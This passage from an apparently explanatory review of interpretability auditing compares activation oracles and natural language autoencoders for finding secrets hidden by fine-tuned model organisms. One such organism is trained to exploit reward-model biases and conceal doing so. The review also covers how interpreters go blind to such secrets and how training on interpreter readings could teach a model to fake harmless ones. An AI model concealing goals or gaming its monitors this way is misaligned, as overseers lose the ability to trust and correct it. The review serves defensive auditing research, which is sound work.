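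The study's headline figures cover only the clue prompts. Its chart presents them as averages over all five situations, but they match the detailed results for the clue prompts alone.

The fixed replies are the harder test. A subject that gives a clue for "moon" may write about the night sky, and an oracle can work out the word from traces of that text in the activations. A stock reply such as "Okay, got it" contains no such clue. The oracle trained on the original model still found the word 68% of the time, but the oracles trained on secret-keeping subjects almost always failed, even when their own subject had hidden a different word. Training an oracle on any of the secret-keeping subjects made it worse at finding secrets in neutral text, and training it on a subject with the same secret also made it worse at naming that word when a clue was available.

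Both losses shrank when the subjects' training was more varied. For cooperative subjects that had also trained on ordinary conversation, the three scores on clue prompts were 78%, 73% and 66%. Strict subjects were hard for every oracle. For strict subjects trained only on the game, the scores on clue prompts were 44%, 39% and 37%, and no oracle found the word when the subjects were responding to a demand for it.

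The failing oracles seem to have kept the information. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracles' own hidden states near the last layer. On clue prompts, the probes picked the right word out of five about 93% of the time, almost the same as for the oracle trained on the original model. But when they used the oracle's output layer to rank all 151,936 tokens from those states, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 in the oracle trained on the original model and 8,788 in the one trained on the leaf subject.

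Each probe was trained and tested on examples from the same fine-tuned models, so it might recognise a model by some other quirk of its fine-tuning and get the word right without detecting the word itself. Bersia and Gaintseva point out this weakness in similar probes on the subjects.

Their ablation experiment avoids this problem by changing the oracle and measuring what it outputs. They switched off an oracle's adapter in six layers at a time while the oracle read clues from the subject it had trained on. Without the adapter in layers 18 to 23, the probability of the hidden word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3, so something the adapter learned in those middle layers was suppressing the word. For "flag", the probability nearly matched that of the oracle trained on the original model, but for "leaf" the increase closed less than a third of the gap. Switching off the adapter in the first six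 layers drove the probability almost to zero. Each figure rests on 20 samples, so the exact factors are rough, but the direction was the same for all five words.

An auditor would not have spotted the problem from the oracle's confidence. On clues from the leaf subject, the oracle trained on that subject gave its top answer an average probability of 86% and "leaf" only 28%. The oracle trained on the original model gave its top answer 80% and "leaf" 63%.

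Finally, Bersia and Gaintseva built a subject with two secrets, leaf and moon, and read it with oracles trained on single-secret subjects. On clue prompts, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.011, compared with 0.069 from the moon oracle. For "moon", the moon oracle gave 0.143 and the leaf oracle 0.239. Each word was less likely under the oracle trained on a subject hiding it. The paper also states that the moon oracle gave "leaf" a higher probability than "moon", which is inconsistent with its reported figures, but the comparison between oracles holds. Both oracles read the same activations, so the blind spot came from the oracle's training.

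### Why the oracles go blind

These oracles could not have inherited the subject's secrecy through its weights. Every oracle in the study is an adapter on the original Qwen3-8B, which never had a secret, and the secret-keeping subjects supplied only activations. The oracle trained on the original model's activations did best, even though it has the same base weights as the others, so shared base weights alone can't explain the failure.

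A more likely explanation is that the oracles learned to ignore something that was always present and never useful. This is an inference from the results, and Bersia and Gaintseva did not test it directly. Suppose that fine-tuning on the game shifts all of a subject's activations in roughly the same direction. On a text $x$, the subject's activation is then

$$h_{\text{subject}}(x) = h_{\text{original}}(x) + s + r(x),$$

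where $s$ is the constant shift, which includes the hidden word, and $r(x)$ is whatever else changed. The questions in an oracle's training are about the text, so the right answer depends on $x$ and never on $s$. An oracle that responds to $s$ by mentioning leaves will lose accuracy, and training will teach it to cancel $s$ out. When an auditor later asks for the secret, $s$ is the part that matters. The oracle trained on the original model never met $s$ and so never learned to cancel it.

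If this is right, the blind spot should be larger when the hidden word is present even in activations from unrelated text, since most of an oracle's training data resembles such text. To measure the word's presence, Bersia and Gaintseva averaged the difference between a subject's activations and the original model's, converted the result into a ranking of all tokens, and found the word's rank. On questions such as "What is 15 times 27?", four of the five words ranked between 352nd and 3,770th in cooperative subjects trained only on the game. When the training also included ordinary conversation, the same four ranked between about 20,800th and 38,900th, much closer to the chance level of about 75,000th. The gap on clue prompts between oracles trained on another secret and those trained on the same secret also fell, from 36 percentage points to 7.

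The word "book" doesn't fit. It ranked about 47,100th on unrelated questions even in the subject trained only on the game, yet the blind spot for it was as large as for the other words. The measure may be at fault, because it also ranked "book" no better than chance on the fixed replies, where the oracle trained on the original model named it 98% of the time. A bigger problem is that this oracle never named any of the words on unrelated questions. The shift must be faint there, and nobody has shown that an oracle can learn to cancel a shift that faint.

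The explanation could also account for the near-total failure on fixed replies. All the subjects learned the same game, so their shifts may share a part that represents "I am hiding a word". An oracle trained on the moon subject would learn to cancel this shared part and would then have trouble reading the leaf subject too. But the training may instead have damaged these oracles more generally.

An experiment that made secret words part of the correct answer gives evidence that usefulness matters. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave verbalizers a bonus for naming the secret words of six subjects, then tested them on seven subjects with different secret words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the rates for wrong secret words mostly stayed below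 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

Two further experiments would test the explanation more directly. One would train an oracle on many subjects with different secrets, so that no single word is always present. The other would keep one subject but add questions whose answer is its secret. If the explanation is right, the blind spot should be smaller in both cases.

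Bersia and Gaintseva caution against generalizing too far from their results, which come from one base model, five common words and one oracle recipe, with adapters for both subjects and oracles. A word in a guessing game may not behave like a backdoor or a real hidden goal. Their ablations narrow down where the suppression happens but don't identify the computation behind it. The study also didn't include an oracle that starts from a secret-keeping model's weights, so it can't show whether secrecy passes from one copy to another.

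For now, an auditor who suspects a model should be wary of training a new oracle on that model's activations. In this study, an oracle trained on the original model did better in nearly every comparison, and the auditor can use it for all the variants.

### An interpreter made from the model organism

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did start from a model trained to conceal something, a model organism built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small, older Anthropic model. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). The supposed biases included a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The makers then trained the organism to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

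The researchers initialized both halves of the NLA from the organism's weights, as they would when auditing a production model. They trained the NLA on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. They tested it on nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe, reading the activation at the token that opens the assistant's reply. As training went on, the descriptions mentioned reward-model bias more often, and some named the Oxford study. The increase was uneven, with a spike about halfway through that the researchers could not explain.

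They also gave the NLA to an auditing agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the organism and inspect its activations. The agent had to trace the odd behaviour to its root cause, which was that the organism had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with the NLA could do this without the organism's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a fixed dictionary of learned features, didn't help. It was trained on the same generic text and had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

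However, the NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks. The researchers had also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The choice of layer mattered too. This NLA read a layer just before the organism's midpoint, while NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through named particular biases but never mentioned reward models.

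The model organism was trained to conceal its motive, but a verbalizer made from its weights still described that motive. This shows that an interpreter doesn't automatically inherit its subject's tendency to conceal.

The result is a little surprising if constant shifts tend to go unreported. An NLA's reconstructor ends with a learned offset that can absorb anything common to all activations, so mentioning it in the description doesn't improve reconstruction. The organism's motive may have been reported because it was not constant. The descriptions mentioned it most often at the token that opens the reply. Information present at only some tokens helps distinguish activations, so including it in a description improves reconstruction. This is speculation, but auditors could test it with an organism whose secret is equally present at every token.

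### Reading or remembering

The verbalizer could have produced the right answer without reading it from the activation. It began as a copy of the organism, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its starting weights contained implicit knowledge of the Oxford documents. Given an activation from a chocolate-filled recipe, it might have read the motive there, or it might have detected only the recipe and supplied the motive from its own weights. The researchers interpret their result as NLA training "eliciting the latent knowledge of the model organism", a phrase compatible with either explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which verbalizers often reported knowledge from their own weights instead of the subject's.

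The sparse autoencoder's failure doesn't show whether the NLAs read the activations or remembered the documents, because the autoencoder had no memory of the documents and also couldn't describe anything outside its dictionary. The difference between layers somewhat favours reading, because if memory were enough, NLAs for the later layer should also have mentioned reward models, assuming they too started from the organism. However, activations from the earlier layer may be better at triggering the memory.

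How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to establish. The verbalizer's memory came from the organism, so it is useful evidence that the organism has at some point learned of reward-model biases. But a remembered motive is no evidence that the motive influenced a particular reply, because it would appear in the description even if the organism had added the chocolate for some other reason.

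The control that would decide is to give the same verbalizer activations from a model without the secret. Here that model is ordinary Haiku 3.5. The auditor should run both models on identical transcripts, including the replies, so that a difference in wording can't produce the difference in descriptions. Adding an NLA made from ordinary Haiku 3.5 gives four combinations:

| | Activations from the organism | Activations from ordinary Haiku 3.5 |
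|---|---|---|
| **NLA made from the organism** | The published audit | Mentions of the motive come from memory |
| **NLA made from ordinary Haiku 3.5** | Mentions of the motive come from reading | Mentions of the motive are accidental |

Suppose the NLA made from the organism names the motive in 60% of its descriptions of the organism's activations. If it also does so in 55% of its descriptions of ordinary Haiku's activations, the motive is coming mostly from the NLA's own weights, whereas a rate of 2% would mean it comes mostly from the organism's activations. Failures of the NLA made from ordinary Haiku are harder to interpret, because that NLA was never exposed to the invented Oxford study and couldn't name it however clearly the activation encoded it. A verbalizer may need some of the subject's concepts to put them into words, as the privileged access hypothesis would suggest.

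Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' account of the audit does not include this comparison. The nearest published equivalent is in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, which took verbalizers trained only on four original models and applied them to twelve variants, each hiding the word moon, ship or snow. The verbalizers could not have learned these secrets in training. When variants of the same model received identical text, the descriptions named the variant's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another variant's word at 2.8% at most. The text and the verbalizer were the same, so the difference must have come from the activations.

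This shows that a verbalizer with no knowledge of a secret can read it from a related model, but not that the verbalizer in the Haiku audit was reading from its subject. A common noun is also much easier to put into words than a motive that depends on a set of invented documents.

Checking an interpreter against models with other secrets can also expose false successes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs on 20 secret words for each of four models and counted how often the descriptions of one subject named another subject's word. This was rare for most words, but the NLAs mentioned "book" for almost every subject and "song" for many. "Book" also had one of the highest success rates in the experiment. An auditor who had tested only the subject hiding "book" would have mistaken the NLA's general tendency to mention that word for a successful reading.

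### Using an old interpreter on a new version

An interpreter made before a secret existed can't have it stored in its weights and can't have learned to ignore it. This is a strong argument for starting from an early checkpoint, as Anthropic usually does for its own NLAs. But later training may change the subject's activations so much that the interpreter no longer describes them well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that interpreters transfer well between versions of Claude, but say they didn't study this carefully.

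Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured transfer by testing how well NLAs trained on four open models reconstructed activations from fine-tuned variants of those models. They also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each activation. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 is about as much as activations typically vary between neutral prompts. The table gives the results for the secret-word variants, 20 per model. Game prompts ask about the secret.

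| Original model | Median shift, game prompts | Change in FVE, game prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

For the three smaller models, the old NLA worked about as well on the variants as on the original, and sometimes better. The exception was Llama, whose activations moved furthest and whose NLA also lost more accuracy for each unit of movement. The loss was about four times as large on game prompts as on neutral ones. Auditors most want to examine prompts like these, which bring out a hidden behaviour, but they would have missed most of the loss if they had checked the interpreter only on neutral text.

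A lower FVE doesn't necessarily make an interpreter useless. The Llama NLA started from a higher baseline, so even its worst results were comparable to those of the Qwen NLA on its original model. It was also among the verbalizers that could tell moon, ship and snow apart. But the audited models in these tests had only been lightly adjusted with adapters. Further training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code changed Qwen2.5-Coder so much that the old NLA became unusable. A production model's later training probably falls between these cases, but no published measurement shows where.

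An auditor with access to both versions can also subtract the old model's activation from the new one's on the same prompt and interpret the difference. This removes most of what the two share and leaves what training added, including any constant shift. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle used such differences to identify a subject fine-tuned on risky financial advice, even though the prompt was harmless. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared methods on that subject and two others with harmful fine-tuning, using an agent that graded each audit from 1 to 5. Oracles averaged 3.18 and NLAs 2.67, while an agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The NLAs scored below the oracles partly because their descriptions tended to open with a label such as "blog-style article", which the grading agent mistook for the main finding.

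Later training can also undermine an interpreter if developers use its readings as a training signal. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a subject for readings that look harmless may teach it to produce such readings whether or not they are accurate.

An auditor who can choose among checkpoints should therefore prefer one from before the suspected behaviour could have appeared, and train the interpreter on that checkpoint's activations. Before relying on the interpreter, the auditor should measure how well it reconstructs the current subject's activations on prompts close to the suspected behaviour. If the fit is poor, an interpreter built from a later checkpoint will probably describe the activations better. But a later checkpoint is also more likely to contain the secret, so an auditor who uses one needs the control with activations from a clean model. An outside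 auditor often can't tell when a behaviour entered training, so the developer should supply dated checkpoints and a record of what each stage of training added.

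## What a separate interpreter costs in accuracy

Even an interpreter built from an early checkpoint shares most of its history with the subject. An auditor who wants more distance has to use a model with its own training history, whose layers have never processed the subject's activations. In order of distance, and taking Llama-3.1-8B (an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights) as the subject, the options are:

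1. a copy of the subject
2. an earlier snapshot of the subject, from before some stage of its training
3. a sibling, meaning a model of the same size and design from the same developer, such as Llama-3-8B
4. a larger model of the same family, such as Llama-3.1-70B
5. a model from another family, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B

Copies and snapshots of the subject model can usually take its activations as they are, but an auditor who uses a larger model or one from another family generally has to translate them first.

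### Translating one model's activations for another

The simplest translation is a learned projection, a matrix $\Pi$ that turns the subject's activation $h_S$ into a vector $\Pi h_S$ of the right length for the interpreter. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers and Llama-3.1-70B's have 8,192, so a projection from one to the other has about 34 million entries.

Researchers find these numbers in two ways. They can run both models on the same text, save both activations at each token, and choose the matrix that minimises

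$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h_I - \Pi h_S\|_2^2\,\right],$$

where $h_I$ is the interpreter's own activation. Or they can start with a random matrix and train it together with the interpreter, so that $\Pi$ changes in whatever way improves the descriptions. They can also use the matching method first and then continue with joint training.

Matching can discard information that an audit needs. It trains $\Pi$ to predict the interpreter's activations, so training tends to drop any part of the subject's activation that has no counterpart in the interpreter. A secret built from an ordinary concept such as "moon" would probably survive, since both models can represent that concept, but a motive that depends on documents only the subject learned from might not. This is an inference from the objective, not an experimental result.

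A projection works best if separately trained models end up with similar representations. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this idea, in which models converge on the same algorithms and recurring patterns but possibly in different internal forms, from a strong version, in which the representations themselves converge. They find better evidence for the weak version, and report that recent studies found the similarity measurements behind the strong one fragile. An auditor therefore can't assume that a single matrix will be enough to map activations between two model families.

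Moving activations into a separate interpreter is more promising when both models belong to the same family. The original design of *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) allowed for a map between two models. The researchers used an affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant vector, to move activations from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B. The activations came from the names of people, places and events, and the larger model's descriptions of them were generally closer to Wikipedia than the smaller model's own descriptions. Some of that improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge, since the layers after the insertion can add information that the activation didn't contain. In the Pythia family, the smaller model was better at the task to begin with, and moving its activations into the larger one helped less.

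*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps to transfer features between small and large models of the same family. Linear probes and steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, still worked after the transfer. Chen and colleagues also started a computation in one model and finished it in the other. Next-token predictions stayed close to normal, but the combination did not fully match the larger model's performance. An affine map is therefore imperfect even between models trained on the same data.

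### How well other models describe Llama's activations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared interpreters that differed to varying degrees from the one model they were interpreting. They released the paper in November 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The study of verbalizers mentioned earlier is by a different Li.

Li and colleagues trained each interpreter on features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activations. The interpreter received a feature as a vector in place of a word and learned to produce its description from Neuronpedia, a public database with short descriptions of the text that activates each feature. They then tested each interpreter on held-out features and on full activations, which were not used in training but more closely match what an audit would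 involve.

Nobody knows the correct description of a full activation, so Li and colleagues scored each description by what it predicts. A simulator model receives the description $E$ of an activation $v$. For each token $t$ of a new text $x$, it guesses how strongly the subject's activation $h_t(x)$ will line up with $v$. The score is the correlation between these guesses, $\hat a_t(x,E)$, and the true values:

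$$\text{score}(E) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{corr}_t\big(\langle h_t(x), v\rangle,\ \hat a_t(x,E)\big)\right].$$

The description "city names" scores high if the subject's activations align with $v$ mainly on city names. For held-out features, a judge model also compared each description with the one in the database.

| Interpreter for Llama-3.1-8B | Held-back features, judge's score | Full activations, simulator score | Similarity to the subject's activations |
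|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | same model |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection matched first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, random projection | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |

Llama-3-8B did as well as the subject itself, so an interpreter doesn't have to be the same model as its subject. It does seem to need similar activations, since scores on full activations mostly fall as similarity falls. The results for Gemma-2-9B are further evidence that good scores don't depend on using the same model. Its chat version, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, scored 57.1 at describing Gemma-2-9B's features, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Chat training probably improved the Instruct version at the task by enough to outweigh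 a small mismatch in activations.

The near-tie is less encouraging for an auditor who wants independence. Networks that start from different random weights have no reason to use the same directions for the same concepts, so Qwen3-8B's similarity of 0.1% is expected. A similarity of 96.6% without any translation suggests that Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share part of their training, though Li and colleagues say only that the two have the same architecture and a very similar training regimen. If that's right, the shared training makes Llama-3-8B a good interpreter but also means it isn't very independent.

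The more distant interpreters did much better on held-back features than on full activations. Qwen3-8B scored 8% lower than the subject model itself on the features and 58% lower on the activations. A simple lookup, which finds the training feature most similar to the new vector and repeats its description, scored 38.9 on full activations, higher than both Qwen3-8B and the 70-billion-weight Llama. Even Llama-3.1-8B with no interpreter training scored 43.3, though Li and colleagues inserted each vector at five strengths and counted the best result. An auditor who tests an interpreter built from a different model only on examples like its training data could badly overestimate its accuracy.

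A larger interpreter did not make up for a poor projection. With a random projection, Llama-3.1-70B scored lowest of all, and matching the projection to its activations beforehand nearly tripled that score. Qwen3-8B never had this preparation, so 21.1 probably understates what a Qwen interpreter could do. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's need for a projection to a difference in width, but their appendix gives both models a width of 4,096. Activations of the right width fit into another model, but that doesn't mean the model can interpret them.

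A copy also learns from far fewer examples. After training on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the training data), Llama-3.1-8B scored about 44 points on full activations, 89% of its final score, while Qwen3-8B scored about 10, 46% of its lower final score. The difference matters most when labelled examples are scarce or expensive.

### One interpreter for several model families

*Universal Activation Verbalizer*, which came out in May 2026, reports a much smaller loss for its main interpreter, Qwen3-4B. Between subject and interpreter sits a translation module, a small network that turns one activation into a series of vectors, which then take the place of words in the interpreter's prompt. (The paper calls this module an adapter, but it is not a LoRA.) The researchers train a separate module for each subject and layer, in two stages:

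1. They freeze the interpreter and train only the module, on about 469,000 examples. From one activation, the interpreter has to reproduce the text up to that point.
2. They train the module further, together with a LoRA on the interpreter, on about 950,000 questions and answers. The questions ask for a person's profession, for example, or the gist of a text that the interpreter never receives.

The first stage gives the module a better starting point, and skipping it lowered every measure of quality. This stage also trains the module in text inversion, the shortcut that other researchers try to discourage in activation oracles. The results therefore show how well a separate interpreter recovers what the audited model has read, but provide little evidence about whether it would find a goal or belief that the text doesn't mention.

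The table gives results for activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer shares the same words in the same order with a reference answer, and BERTScore measures how similar the two are in meaning.

| Interpreter | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, same method | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Activation oracle made from the same Llama | 0.273 | 0.362 |
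| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

Qwen3-4B, with half as many weights as Llama, scored within 5% of Llama on both measures when reading Llama's activations, and roughly matched an activation oracle made from Llama. It was less accurate mostly on specific facts, where its ROUGE-L was 0.265 compared with Llama's 0.295. On classification questions, it matched Llama. Auditors often need specific facts, so the overall average somewhat understates how much accuracy they would lose.

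Qwen3-14B interpreted Llama's activations better than Llama did. A larger interpreter from another family can therefore do better than a copy of the audited model, at least at recovering text. Some of Qwen3-14B's lead may come from better guessing, because fine-tuning the interpreter considerably improved performance on classification questions even when no activation was provided.

A small interpreter can also handle a much larger subject. Qwen3-4B got its best scores on Yi-1.5-34B, with a ROUGE-L of 0.299 and a BERTScore of 0.377. A small interpreter can save computing time too. For Gemma-3-12B, using Qwen3-4B instead of the subject itself cut the second training stage from 26.5 to 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data.

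The researchers also trained the interpreter's LoRA on one subject, froze it, and trained only a new translation module for the next subject. For the Llama subject, ROUGE-L dropped from 0.274 to 0.257. An auditor might accept that loss because most of the interpreter would never have trained on the suspect model's activations. The oracles in the secret-word experiments developed their blind spots through such training. The new module would still train on the suspect model's activations, and could in principle learn to ignore the same things.

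Li and colleagues' Qwen interpreter scored less than half as high as the subject itself, while the one in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* scored almost as high as its subject. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the training probably explains a good part of the gap. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a random matrix, trained it on single features and tested it on full activations. The Qwen3-4B interpreter in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* had a larger, nonlinear module, a separate stage for learning the translation, and training on the same kind of activation as in the test. Its questions were also about texts of at most 64 tokens. Much of the accuracy lost by using a separate interpreter therefore seems to be due to translation, and more training can reduce that loss. Neither study tested a subject with a hidden behaviour, so it is still unknown how much accuracy a separate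 interpreter would lose in finding one.

### Privileged access and its critics

Li and colleagues interpret their results as support for the privileged access hypothesis. But a copy's advantage could have two quite different causes.

A copy of the subject has two advantages over a separate interpreter. The first is compatibility, since a copy needs no translation to read the subject's activations. The second is self-knowledge, since the copy's weights contain information about how the subject behaves that isn't in the activation. An auditor can make up for a lack of compatibility with a better projection or a larger interpreter. No projection can supply self-knowledge, but that knowledge comes from the copy's weights and not from reading the activation.

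If compatibility is the cause, the advantage is architectural and has nothing to do with introspection. Li and colleagues' results on feature descriptions fit this well, and they propose that similar activations predict good explanations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue more generally in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that using internal states is no sign of introspection, because a language model does all its work through them. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review relies on its internal states too, but that doesn't show that it is examining its own representation of sentiment. For introspection in a strong sense, Singh and colleagues require that the model's report depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and that the model represent facts about those states, such as "my normal state has changed".

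Singh and colleagues tested two kinds of evidence that others had offered for introspection. In the first test, models predicted labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input did as well as the models. In the second, models had to detect tampering with their activations. Four open models often mistook a suggestive prompt for tampering, which suggests that they detect something unusual but cannot identify its source. Singh and colleagues did not repeat Li and colleagues' experiments, so their results undermine general claims of introspection but not the advantage that Li and colleagues measured for copies.

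Two further experiments by Li and colleagues are harder to explain by compatibility. In the first, which uses activation patching, the subject processes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The interpreter predicts whether the subject's answer changes, and to what. In the second, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the interpreter predicts the subject's answer without the hint. The table shows how often the interpreter's prediction was exactly right.

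| Subject | Task | Subject as its own interpreter | Other model as interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Patching | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Patching | 48.6% | 41.7% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint removal | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hint removal | 63.8% | 56.7% (Qwen3-8B) |

The copies were more accurate in every comparison, but the activation contributed little to their accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the patching task without giving it the activation, its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than that of Llama-3.1-8B, which did receive the activation. In the hint task, no interpreter receives an activation. A copy can succeed there by working out how it would answer the question without the hint, since the subject would probably answer in the same way. Singh and colleagues point out that this kind of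 simulation could also explain an earlier success at self-prediction.

A copy's ability to simulate the subject helps an auditor forecast the subject's behaviour, but it is a source of error when the auditor wants to know what an activation contains. Similarly, a verbalizer made from a model organism may bring memories from that model into its descriptions. A copy's higher score on these two tasks is therefore weak evidence that it reads activations better.

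### Conflicting tests on predicting behaviour

Two studies from 2026 tested self-knowledge on behaviour alone and reached opposite conclusions. In February, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of an answer helps others predict its next one. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a patient who differs in at most two respects, once with the explanation and once without. If $A$ is the accuracy of these predictions, the normalized simulatability gain is

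$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% has an NSG of 30%, because it removes 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, self-explanations had an NSG of 11% to 37%.

To test for self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell in all five families tested, least for Gemma 3 (1.7 percentage points) and most for GPT-5 (4.3). Part of the advantage of self-explanation may come from the hidden reasoning that some models write before answering, which only the model itself can access. Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning but still had a small advantage.

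The comparison is a little unfair to outside models, because the other model was explaining its own answer, which happened to be the same, and wasn't trying to explain the first model. Even so, its explanations kept 88% to 95% of the benefit. Self-explanations aren't safe to rely on either. Mayne and colleagues found that roughly 5% to 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found no self-knowledge. (Adam Karvonen also led the original work on activation oracles.) The researchers looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find its cause. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Each experiment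 tests a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, so the researchers know whether the claim is true.

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained to judge claims about themselves and, separately, about each other, with 23,944 examples in each case. On more than a thousand new claims about each model, the other model was as accurate as the model itself.

Li and colleagues had found a large advantage on the hint task with the same pair of models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ, but suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that the behaviour was so varied that both models were still learning the subject's general habits, before any private knowledge could make a difference. The hint task is also easier to simulate, because a copy can answer a multiple-choice question without its hint in one step but can't as easily work out an entire new response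 to an edited prompt. Barez and colleagues, who surveyed the evidence in November 2026, conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

If the February result is the better guide, an auditor who ignores the subject's own explanations loses a little information. The models in that study had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but a subject with something to hide might mislead an auditor. If the August result is the better guide, the auditor can instead train an outside model on records of the subject's behaviour and lose nothing. Neither study compared interpreters that read activations, so their results don't show how much accuracy an auditor would lose by using a foreign activation oracle.

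The August study also found that interpreters made from Gemma-3-27B didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 judge claims about why Gemma did something odd on an ordinary prompt. Opus's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a true claim above a false one, was 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.810 with an activation oracle added and 0.808 with an NLA added. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but included a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit did change the behaviour. Since these copies didn't improve accuracy on such questions, a separate interpreter would have no improvement to lose. Secrets that researchers implant by fine-tuning are different, because they show up in activations as content that the prompt can't explain.

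### Choosing between the options

A copy still takes the least work for a first look at an unfamiliar model, since it needs no translation and learns from few examples. A sibling like Llama-3-8B is almost as accurate but probably adds little independence. A larger model from the same family has separate weights, but its developer has usually trained it on much the same data, and in Li and colleagues' test it still scored about a third lower.

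An auditor who wants an independent interpreter should therefore go straight to another model family and put the effort into translating the activations. Before relying on that interpreter, the auditor should compare it with a copy of the target model on a model organism whose secret resembles the suspected one, because an interpreter that scores well on ordinary text may still fail there. An interpreter with separate weights may also make the same mistakes as a copy.

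The table gives each interpreter's score as a percentage of the score a copy of the subject got on the same test. The two tests measure different things, so the percentages are comparable only within a column. The earlier snapshot has no score because neither study tested one. The closest evidence comes from older NLAs, which kept most of their accuracy on lightly fine-tuned variants of three models but lost a good deal on a fourth.

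| Interpreter | Describing full activations (Li and colleagues) | Answering questions about the text, ROUGE-L (*Universal Activation Verbalizer*) | What it still shares with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100% | 100% | All weights and training up to the moment of copying |
| Earlier snapshot | not tested | not tested | All training before the snapshot |
| Later chat version (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 94% | not tested | All of the subject's training, plus more of its own |
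| Sibling (Llama-3-8B) | 99% | not tested | Developer, design, much of the data, probably some early training |
| Larger model, same family (Llama-3.1-70B) | 68% with a matched projection, 25% with a random one | not tested | Developer, training method and much of the data |
| Another family (Qwen) | 42% with a random projection | 96% for Qwen3-4B, 103% for Qwen3-14B | Probably some public web text, and a translation trained on the subject's activations |

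## Testing whether the interpreter reads the activations or guesses

A Qwen interpreter can match a copy of the subject on a benchmark, but a benchmark score doesn't show how either of them arrived at its answers. Suppose that a Chinese language model has just refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. An auditor gives its activations to an interpreter and asks whether the model is withholding information about the protests. The interpreter answers yes, which is correct. It could have reached that answer in four ways:

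- It detected in the activations that the subject was suppressing facts.
- It had learned from its own training data that Chinese models avoid this topic. Researchers call the facts a model picks up in training its parametric knowledge.
- It took a hint from the question, since auditors rarely ask about withheld information unless they suspect it.
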